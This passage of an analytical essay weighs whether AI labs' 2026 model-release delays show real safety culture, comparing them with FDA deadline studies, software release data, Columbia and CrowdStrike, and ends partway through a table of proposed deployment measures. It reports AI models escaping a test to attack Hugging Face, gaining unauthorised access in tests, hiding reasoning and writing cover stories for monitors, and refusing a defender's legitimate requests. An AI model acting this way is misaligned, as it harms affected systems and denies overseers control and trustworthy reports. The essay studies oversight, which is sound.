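### What the companies held back

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 shortly before its planned launch, and OpenAI's head of research, Aidan Clark, explained that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Once people have copied such a model, OpenAI can't withdraw it or repair its safeguards. A staged rollout isn't possible either, so the company has to find every serious fault before launch.

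OpenAI had less say over GPT-5.6. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House asked for the delay because of concerns about hacking, and cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with executives. OpenAI agreed but said that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", since it keeps the best tools from people who need them. That same month, the White House had ordered Anthropic to suspend use of its Fable and Mythos models. Few companies would have refused a request after seeing that order, so the delay is almost no evidence about OpenAI's own priorities.

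The Astra delay had more to do with OpenAI's own rules. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. A model at that level can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight. OpenAI stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the pause lasted two weeks.

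OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing its predecessor, Astra, because OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, explains that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) treats it as a cancellation. Either way, customers had a newer version within about seven weeks.

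Anthropic disclosed two separate measures on 30 November, and some news stories confused them. First, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, weren't yet good enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on this pause. Second, Anthropic moved the start of a future model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that this second delay did not affect the models already on sale.

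### What the delays cost

Economists call an action a costly signal if someone who was only pretending would lose too much by taking it. A delay that loses a company little is a poor signal of care, because a careless company could accept it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful lab would accept such a delay with probability 0.9 and a careless lab with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an observer who was 50% confident that the lab is careful becomes 60% confident after seeing the delay. For a delay that loses the lab a lot, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.1. The ratio is then 5, and the observer's confidence rises from 50% to 83%.

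Delaying the open-weight model cost OpenAI hardly any revenue, because the delay lasted about three weeks and the model was going to be free. Restricting Mythos Preview cost Anthropic more, since it gave up about two months of selling its strongest model to the public. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, called the June release "deliberately more conservative". But a restriction of this kind is also good advertising, because banks and governments learn from it that the model is extremely good at hacking.

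OpenAI faced the same mixture with Astra. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, yet it gave only a handful of partners full use of Astra's hacking abilities. These included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, which are probably among the customers most willing to pay. Caution can also hurt other people. When Hugging Face was fighting off OpenAI's models, it tried to use Anthropic's models, but they refused because the requests looked like an attack, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

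Withholding GPT-6.1 was probably less expensive for OpenAI than the timing suggests. The decision came the day before its annual developer conference, an obvious occasion for showing a new model, but GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old and still on sale, so customers missed an upgrade and still had a product. If OpenAI had gone ahead, a second escape so soon after the Hugging Face attack could have cost it far more than a few weeks' sales. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

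The relevant measure is therefore the net cost of waiting, which is the sales a company loses minus the damage it expects to avoid. After a public disaster, even a careless company may find it cheaper to wait. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra, its training pauses and the decision on GPT-6.1 all followed the same attack within about ten weeks, so they are far from independent evidence.

Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its training delay, which would make the delay better evidence of its safety culture. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests that summer, so it wasn't acting on theory alone. But the delay had no obvious immediate financial cost. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, whereas Alphabet's had fallen sharply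 after Bard's telescope mistake. One morning's share price is a noisy measure, particularly since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had spread that weekend.

Moving staff was probably a bigger sacrifice. Amodei said that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. People with their skills are scarce, and their old projects will suffer. The pause on general releases may be a bigger sacrifice still, because it delays products that Anthropic could be selling, but the company hasn't said how many launches it pushed back or for how long.

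### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei defended the training delay as a real sacrifice, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The day after his essay appeared, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published a much smaller figure. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the nominal six weeks. The effect is small because Anthropic put off one training run without stopping its research. Staff can keep looking for better training methods with the models they have, and can presumably use the idle chips for experiments, so a run that starts in January should use better methods than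 one that started in November. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the postponement.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Lifland's figure concerns the benefit to the world, and a delay can hurt a company while protecting almost nobody. What Anthropic gives up is better evidence of its priorities, so Amodei's comparison with rivals is more relevant. But Lifland's estimate also helps show how much Anthropic gives up. If research barely slows, Anthropic loses little of its technical lead, and the main loss is that a new product reaches customers up to six weeks later.

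Outsiders can't easily confirm even that. When the passage was posted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on such an obvious trick. That reply is reasonable, since many employees could contradict Amodei's specific public statement.

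Forecasters took a smaller promise in the same essay more seriously. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models' capabilities. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for everyone. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the idea through the AI Futures Project's model. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

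| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

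The wait has a larger effect than the training delay because it applies again to every new model. It still gains only weeks, since researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and the promise to slowing down to 85. His criticism of the size of the benefit is fair. But the wait is more interesting as evidence about culture than its length suggests, because it restricts the company's own use of its best tool and brings no obvious commercial return.

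Commenting on OpenAI's August pause, former OpenAI director Helen Toner argued that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. That is a better standard than a count of days. By that standard, it is worth watching what Anthropic does in January if its security and alignment aren't ready. Amodei has said the company may extend the delay.

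### Other reasons to wait

Safety isn't the only reason to hold a model back, and the other reasons often point the same way.

**Government pressure** explains the GPT-5.6 delay almost completely, but it explains the others less well. OpenAI volunteered its plan to delay Astra, according to a White House official quoted by Axios. It withheld GPT-6.1 the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump, and the meeting may have affected the timing. The New York Times report about the warnings that OpenAI's executives had dismissed also appeared the next day. Newspapers usually ask a company for comment before publishing, so OpenAI may have known the article was coming.

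A company that is short of computing power loses less by pausing its training, because customers and training runs compete for the same chips. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of Astra was straining its capacity. At about the same time, Altman was discussing a voluntary safety pause with staff (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). There is no evidence that the shortage caused OpenAI's pauses, but it reduced what the company lost by pausing.

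Before Anthropic listed its shares in November, Karpf (2026) warned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* against letting Amodei set the industry's pace, because his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader benefits if everyone slows down, because it keeps its lead. That could explain Amodei's calls for the whole industry to slow, but not a six-week delay that applies to Anthropic alone. Anthropic also announced the delay after the listing, too late to help sell the new shares. In any case, both companies were preparing to list when, in August, OpenAI paused some work and Anthropic said it didn't need to.

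A delay can help a lab answer its critics and keep its staff. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. At OpenAI, the pressure came from staff. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that even more of the company's researchers would have followed without the August pause.

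Pressure from critics and staff is the hardest motive to separate from a good safety culture. If a company slows down because its engineers would otherwise resign, its chief executive may care only about keeping them, but the engineers' priorities still helped shape the decision. Investors can push in the other direction. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, though another investor found them credible.

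*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes Amodei's general claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways that aren't obvious. His account fits the record better than an explanation based on any single motive.

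### Models that only the staff can use

All these delays concern models that the public knew about. Internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work before or without public release, is much harder to see. A launch date doesn't show when internal deployment began.

Suppose two labs finish equally strong models on 1 January. The first tests its model for a month, then opens it to staff and the public on 1 February. The second gives its model to staff on 2 January, after almost no testing, and releases it to the public on 1 July. Its engineers start using the model 30 days sooner than the first lab's and have six months to build the next model with its help. Someone comparing only launch dates would still think the second lab was more careful, because it released its model five months later.

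Keeping a model from the public prevents outsiders from misusing it, but if the company uses it internally, the model could still escape, sabotage code or help build a successor that nobody can control. The Hugging Face attack is the clearest case. According to Forlini, a model that OpenAI has never released or named played a key role in the attack, and the company learned of it a week later. OpenAI has since deactivated the model. Without the attack, outsiders would probably never have heard of the model or its cancellation.

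Employees at both companies worry about models like this one. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the labs' unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees no longer think such models can be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some staff want the labs to stop training new models, while others would keep the strongest models for internal use only.

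The sources are anonymous, and frightened employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied in its reply that the stronger models exist. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

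If labs do keep their best models for themselves, launch speed will become a misleading measure of caution, because a lab that launched nothing would look the most careful. Google once looked careful for the same reason, when it did not release its chatbot Meena. The public would also stop finding faults in those models, which was the main benefit OpenAI claimed for releasing models step by step.

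Early internal use isn't careless in itself, since a sensible staged rollout also starts with employees. The important question is which checks come first, and both companies have recently described some:

- Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, Amodei said. It has also given outside evaluators "employee-like access".
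- OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it withheld GPT-6.1. It argued that developers should have to document a model's safety in a structured way before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.
- OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one to the next. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

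These steps put the checks where much of the danger now is, and are probably better evidence of care than a late launch. But neither company publishes the date staff get each model, so outsiders can't tell whether a check took three weeks or an afternoon.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Both companies have also written that their caution may depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says this in the April 2025 clause about rivals with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic weakened that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

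OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's concern rest on slightly different arguments. The case for OpenAI's clause is that once a dangerous ability is on sale elsewhere, withholding it protects few people and sends customers to a less careful supplier. Anthropic's concern is about who leads. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argued that if the chance of things going well is about 80% when the careful lab develops AI quickly, and only 60% when anyone else does, then the careful lab makes a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

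The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the lab being right that it is the careful one. People at every leading lab can believe that theirs is the 80% lab. If they all act on that belief, they will all race, and most of them will have been wrong. The comparison also leaves out the option of slowing down without stopping, which both companies did in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that a lab that races to set a good example pushes other labs both to copy the example and to race. He doesn't think the example is worth the extra racing, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

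Amodei argues that AI companies can set limits together. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that the industry must improve models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

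Lifland would reverse the order. Developers would pause their AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and governments would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The research would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This plan also depends on a rival, so the disagreement is largely about what a lab should do before it knows how the rival will respond. Others don't want to leave the decision to the companies alone. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough and that governments should step in. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices.

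Both companies have recently been more cautious than these clauses require. OpenAI slowed Astra in August because its framework required it, even though Anthropic declared the same month that it didn't need to pause its most capable models. OpenAI could have cited its rival and looked for a way around the rule. Its decision to slow down is better evidence of its priorities than the clause itself, although it announced within days that it was rewriting the framework. Anthropic delayed its training after dropping the promise that might have obliged it to wait. By then OpenAI had lost several weeks to its own pauses, so Anthropic was risking less of its lead than it would have been in the summer.

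Clauses like OpenAI's are also hard to apply honestly, because a lab would have to know whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable with its own. In November, Altman said he didn't know whether Anthropic was developing AI safely.

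## Does moving faster cause more failures in other industries?

AI companies have made too few launches, and people disagree too much about which ones failed, for researchers to tell whether haste causes harm. Drug regulation and software have better data, because researchers can compare hundreds of hurried decisions with unhurried ones and track the results. Accident investigations cover single cases, but investigators can demand emails and meeting minutes, so they can learn how people under a deadline respond to a warning.

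### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees and gave it deadlines in return. The FDA had to finish 90% of reviews within six months for "priority" drugs, which improve on existing treatments, and within 12 months (later ten) for the rest. If it missed the target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff.

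In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Withdrawals are rare, so the 5.5 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

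The FDA then found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted them in a letter to the journal but replied that the FDA's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 near-deadline drugs, 15% had severe safety problems, against 5% of 226 others. The odds ratio is therefore about 3.4:

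(0.15 / 0.85) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 3.4

That is still a big difference, but it rests on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If the records had put four of those 13 in the wrong group, the true ratio would be about 1.7, so a dispute over a few entries could change the result substantially.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger follow-up, reached the same conclusion. It first showed that the deadlines changed the FDA's timing. Once they existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals had not clustered this way before 1992. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, approval near the deadline was associated with 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.27 times the odds of a boxed warning. The paper suggests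 that the problem arises at the end of the review, when staff run short of time to discuss the label and how to communicate the risks.

But perhaps nobody rushed, and difficult drugs take until the deadline while easy ones get through early. A study by Downing and colleagues, whose abstract appears in katheride's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, gives this explanation some support. It followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, but drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. That could mean that the fastest reviews were of the easy drugs. Either way, these results make it hard to use the length of a review as a measure of its quality.

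Schick, Miller and colleagues used the FDA's internal database to examine 219 drugs and found no link between the review time window and later warnings or withdrawals (*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, 2017). But only 11 of those drugs had been withdrawn, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### The December surge

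A better test would use a deadline unrelated to how difficult the drug is to review. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) use the end of the calendar year in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. December accounts for 15% of American drug approvals and 21% of those in a sample covering Europe and East Asia, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. No regulator they knew of is formally judged by its output for the calendar year, and they think reviewers simply want to finish pending work before the year ends.

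Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same diseases approved at other times. The excess was larger in years when more of the approvals fell in December. Cohen and colleagues checked whether companies were timing their weaker applications to land in a busy month. They found no sign of this, since drugs with formal deadlines in December were no riskier than others. The drugs approved in December were also no more novel.

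This is probably the best evidence that rushing itself does harm, though counts of adverse effects are a rough measure. Doctors and patients report only some of these effects, and widely used drugs get more reports than rarely used ones. The December result held after an adjustment for the size of a drug's American market.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that these faster approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. They note that this doesn't settle whether faster approval is bad overall, because they couldn't count the patients who benefited from the drugs, and because laxer reviews in December might save lives if regulators are usually too cautious. Relaxing reviews in December would still be an arbitrary way to correct excessive caution, since drugs reviewed just before Christmas don't need less scrutiny than others.

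The FDA has since tried going much faster, with a pilot programme that promised one- to two-month reviews for drugs that served national priorities. Peter Stein, a former head of its Office of New Drugs, said the timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*). The FDA has reportedly shelved the programme after awarding 22 vouchers, although the health department says it is continuing (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). It is too early to say whether the drugs were less safe, because among the drugs in Downing's study that later had a safety event, the first one typically came 4.2 years after approval.

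### Software that ships every day

Software engineers view speed more favourably. Much of this view comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a Google research programme that has surveyed software teams for over a decade and became known for four measures.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | How often a team releases changes to users |
| Lead time for changes | Time from an engineer submitting a change to users receiving it |
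| Change failure rate | Share of releases that cause a failure somebody has to fix |
| Time to restore service | How long recovery from such a failure takes |

The first two measure speed and the last two measure stability. DORA found that the best teams did better on both, although people had expected a trade-off. *DORA 2025 Faster But Are We Any Better* (2025) reports that some of these teams released changes hundreds of times a day and had lower failure rates than their peers.

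Part of this is arithmetic. If a team makes 100 changes, each with a 1% chance of breaking something, and ships them all together, the release fails with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If it ships them one at a time, each release has a 1% chance of failing. The team's change failure rate drops from 63% to 1%, but its engineers still make an average of one mistake per 100 changes.

The small releases are still safer because a team that releases one change at a time knows which change caused a failure and can undo it in minutes. If a release of 100 changes fails, someone has to work out which one caused the failure, and withdrawing the release also removes the 99 good changes.

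DORA's evidence also has the usual weaknesses of a survey. Respondents report their own team's performance, and a team that doesn't look for failures will report few of them. A team might also release often because its software rarely breaks, rather than the other way around. Or good engineers and a sensible manager could explain both the frequent releases and the low failure rate. The survey therefore gives little reason to expect a badly run team to become safer just by releasing more often.

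In AI-assisted programming, delivery speed and stability do not always improve together. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and describe AI as amplifying whatever an organisation already does well or badly. RedMonk (2025), a software analyst firm, points out that the link between using AI and delivering more software had turned from negative to positive within a year. The link with instability had not improved, and according to the DORA report, AI adoption "is currently associated with increasing instability".

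A likely reason is that AI speeds up writing code more than it speeds up checking it. Without good foundations, the gains are often "lost to downstream chaos", according to Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Harvey, of DORA, told TechTarget that the order of events was no surprise, since there is always pressure to move faster "and then stability kind of comes second". This is consistent with the earlier finding in favour of speed, because the fast teams did well when testing and recovery kept pace with the releases. DORA has also stopped sorting teams into tiers from "low" to "elite". According to RedMonk, it now describes seven types of team, using eight measures that include burnout and friction.

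### Firefox changes its schedule

Firefox offers something closer to an experiment, because researchers could compare the same product before and after a change in release schedule. In 2011, Mozilla moved the browser from long, irregular release cycles to one release every six weeks.

In the main comparison, summarised in *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017), the short cycles did not bring significantly more bugs, and Mozilla was faster to fix the bugs that did reach users. But users ran into bugs sooner after starting the program. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) describes another team's comparison of 72,114 issue reports from before and after the switch to short cycles. Developers fixed issues faster after the switch, but the finished fixes took longer to get into a release.

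Mozilla's release process helps explain that last result. A new version came out every six weeks, but each change normally spent about six weeks in each of several test channels, moving to a larger audience each time. An ordinary change could therefore take four months to reach most users. Mozilla could release often and still test at length because it had several versions in testing at once. Someone who saw only the release dates would have thought that testing had become much shorter.

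Mozilla could also "uplift" an urgent patch, moving it straight into a more stable channel and skipping the waiting time that made its frequent releases safe. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* warns that such patches upset the balance between new work and quality and could introduce new faults. An uplift is still sometimes the safest choice, since a security hole shouldn't stay open for four months.

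### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave the organisational causes as much weight as the foam. The investigators who coined the term "safety culture" after Chernobyl had taken a similar approach.

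NASA had received a warning a few months earlier, when foam from the same part of the tank hit another shuttle during launch. But NASA's managers wanted to finish Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by a fixed date in early 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes "intense schedule pressure driven by an artificial requirement". NASA kept flying the shuttles and postponed the deadline for explaining the foam loss until after Columbia's mission.

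The schedule also changed how managers thought about the foam problem. By Columbia's flight, they saw foam damage mainly as a repair job that might delay the next launch. Engineers who feared the wing was damaged asked for pictures of it in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the engineers' concerns were "defeated by" both a belief that foam could not hurt the shuttle and the need to keep to the schedule.

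The belief had some basis. Shuttles had flown more than 100 times, usually shedding some foam, and none had been lost because of it. But by the rule of three, even after 110 flights without such a loss, the upper limit on the risk is still about 3/110, or one in 37 per flight. NASA also did not know why the foam came off, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*.

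Nobody can tell from one accident how much the deadline mattered. The managers might have dismissed the foam with all the time in the world, and most big projects have schedule pressure for an investigator to find. What Columbia adds to the drug studies is a believable account of how the harm happens. A deadline doesn't have to make anyone ignore a warning, because it can do enough damage by turning a question about safety into a question about delay. (OpenAI's executives reportedly answered two employees' worries about monitoring by citing the release date.)

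### Seventy-eight minutes at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. It updated this software in two ways. New versions of the program went through staged testing, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But small files describing new kinds of attack went to every customer at once, because attackers move so quickly that a defence may be useless a week later.

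On 19 July 2024, a small update file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Similar files had worked without trouble for months. The new file made CrowdStrike's program read a 21st value when the program supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing value crashed Windows. An automatic checker should have rejected the file, but it also had a bug.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which is very fast by most standards, but this helped only the computers that hadn't already crashed. Many of the others couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand, and airlines and hospitals were disrupted for days.

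A very short staged rollout would have prevented most of this. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited 15 minutes, about 85,000 computers would have crashed and the rollout would have stopped there. That delay would have reduced protection against attackers very little. CrowdStrike later promised to stage these updates too and to give customers more control over them.

The company had a careful process for changes it considered risky, but the failure came from a change it considered routine. Mozilla's uplifts carry the same danger, although Mozilla at least treats them as exceptions.

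### What carries over to AI products

Deadlines look most harmful where people have to weigh evidence and could still say no. Judging a drug's label, the foam on a shuttle, or an odd test result in the last week before a model's launch takes careful thought. When OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's launch date before the main safety tests had begun, it put its testers in much the same position as an FDA reviewer in the sixth month. But Congress imposed the FDA's deadlines, while a lab normally picks its own launch date and can move it, so the December drugs are a closer parallel and the lab has less of an excuse.

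Some changes to AI products behave like ordinary software updates. A company can stop showing AI answers for a class of questions, tighten a filter or restore an old system prompt within hours, and it can undo the change if it was wrong. Making these changes quickly is mostly good, provided that the company tries them on a few users first. But a system prompt can need as much checking as a program, as Grok's trouble with altered instructions showed.

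The comparison with software works less well for a new or retrained model, because DORA's measures depend on a team recognising its failures. A crashed server is easy to count, but a chatbot that flatters users can look like a success, as GPT-4o did at first. The team then records a change failure rate of zero, and releasing more often can't help while its measures miss the problem.

A small change to a model can also have large effects. In most software, a new payment page won't alter the spelling checker, but retraining a model adjusts the parameters that produce all its answers, so a change meant to improve its tone can affect what it says to someone in distress. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o as a routine update. To ship models safely in small steps, a company would need to repeat most of its tests at each step. If those tests take five working days, it can release about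 one change a week. A team with 20 changes waiting will be tempted to bundle them into the kind of large release that DORA's best teams avoid, and the changes may interact inside the model.

A company can restore last month's chatbot, but it can't undo some other harms, such as the copying of an open-weight model, the spread of a sexual image, or a break-in by one of its agents. CrowdStrike's customers, by contrast, got their computers back. Where a single failure could be that serious, releasing a product and fixing it quickly is a poor plan even for a company that is quick, and the hundreds of safe daily releases at a good software firm are little evidence that it would work.

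## Which deployment measures could outsiders credibly track?

Researchers could study hurried drug approvals because public records show when the FDA approved each drug and which drugs later left the market. Nobody keeps similar records for AI launches, but outsiders can compile rough ones from system cards, company posts and news reports. Nine measures seem worth tracking.

Five are intervals: the testing window, document lag, exposure ramp, time to detection and time to containment. Response lag doesn't make the list, because labs now launch so often that most near misses with a rival mean nothing. The remaining four are:

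- **Version match:** whether the model that went through the final safety tests is the one customers received.
- **Outsider share:** of the faults that became public, the fraction that a user, reporter or independent researcher noticed before the company did.
- **Repeat faults:** faults of a kind that the company had already acknowledged and said it would fix.
- **Reforms completed:** the share of a company's promises after a failure that an outsider can confirm a year later.

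| Measure | Public source | When to update | Main flaw | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing window | System cards, testers' reports | Each major launch | The start date is usually missing | Send testers an early version and count from then |
| Document lag | Launch posts, system cards | Each major launch | It ignores what the card contains | Publish a thin card on the day |
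| Version match | System cards, surveys of labs | Each major launch | Nobody has defined a "minor" change | Call every change minor |
| Exposure ramp | Launch posts, published user numbers | Each expansion | Companies rarely give user numbers for each step | Call a release to millions a preview |
| Time to detection | Post-mortems, early complaints | Each failure | People disagree about what counts as noticing | Start the clock late or deny earlier warnings |
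| Time to containment | Post-mortems, outsiders' retests | Each failure | "Most of the effect" is a judgement | Fix only the examples in the press |
| Outsider share | Post-mortems, security notices | Yearly | Companies needn't reveal what they find | Announce many trivial in-house finds |
| Repeat faults | News archives, incident databases | Yearly | People group faults differently | Give each failure a narrow, new-sounding cause |
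| Reforms completed | Post-mortems, later system cards | Yearly | Many promises are uncheckable | Promise what is already under way |

Document lag is one of the easiest of these measures to game. A company that wants a lag of zero can publish ten pages on launch day and the other ninety a month later. Tracking the measures in pairs makes gaming them harder. Saving each version of the card along with the document lag reveals late additions. A long testing window should be paired with a version match, since a lab can easily lengthen the window by sending out an early model. Quick containment of a fault is stronger evidence if the same fault hasn't come back a year later.

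Companies will sometimes say, when asked, whether the model they released is the version they tested. The Future of Life Institute surveys labs for a report card that it publishes twice a year. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai said that their latest flagship was the same version that had gone through the final tests. Google said it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and had not mentioned them in the model card. It still selected the answer for companies that describe all such changes, saying it had described them in a report on the previous model. The answer printed for OpenAI is also about Gemini, evidently because of a copying error, so OpenAI's real answer is unknown.

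A company that decides for itself which changes are minor can pass this measure whenever it likes. Google's changes may well have been trivial, but OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o as a routine update.

A company that pays outside researchers to attack its products will raise its outsider share and look worse for doing something sensible. Discoveries that the company invited should therefore count as its own. The measure does give labs a reason to disclose what they find in-house, since a lab that doesn't will look as if it found nothing.

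To track promised reforms, an observer should record each promise on the day the company makes it and note whether outsiders could check it. A promise to do something "in some cases" should be marked as uncheckable. If the observer waits a year to make the list, the company can present whatever it happened to do in the meantime as what it promised.

### Four launches, mostly unknown

The table below shows the measures for four products, based on public dates. A share can't be calculated from a single fault, so the outsider share row lists whoever first noticed each product's main fault.

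| Measure | Bing, February 2023 | Bard, March 2023 | AI Overviews, May 2024 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
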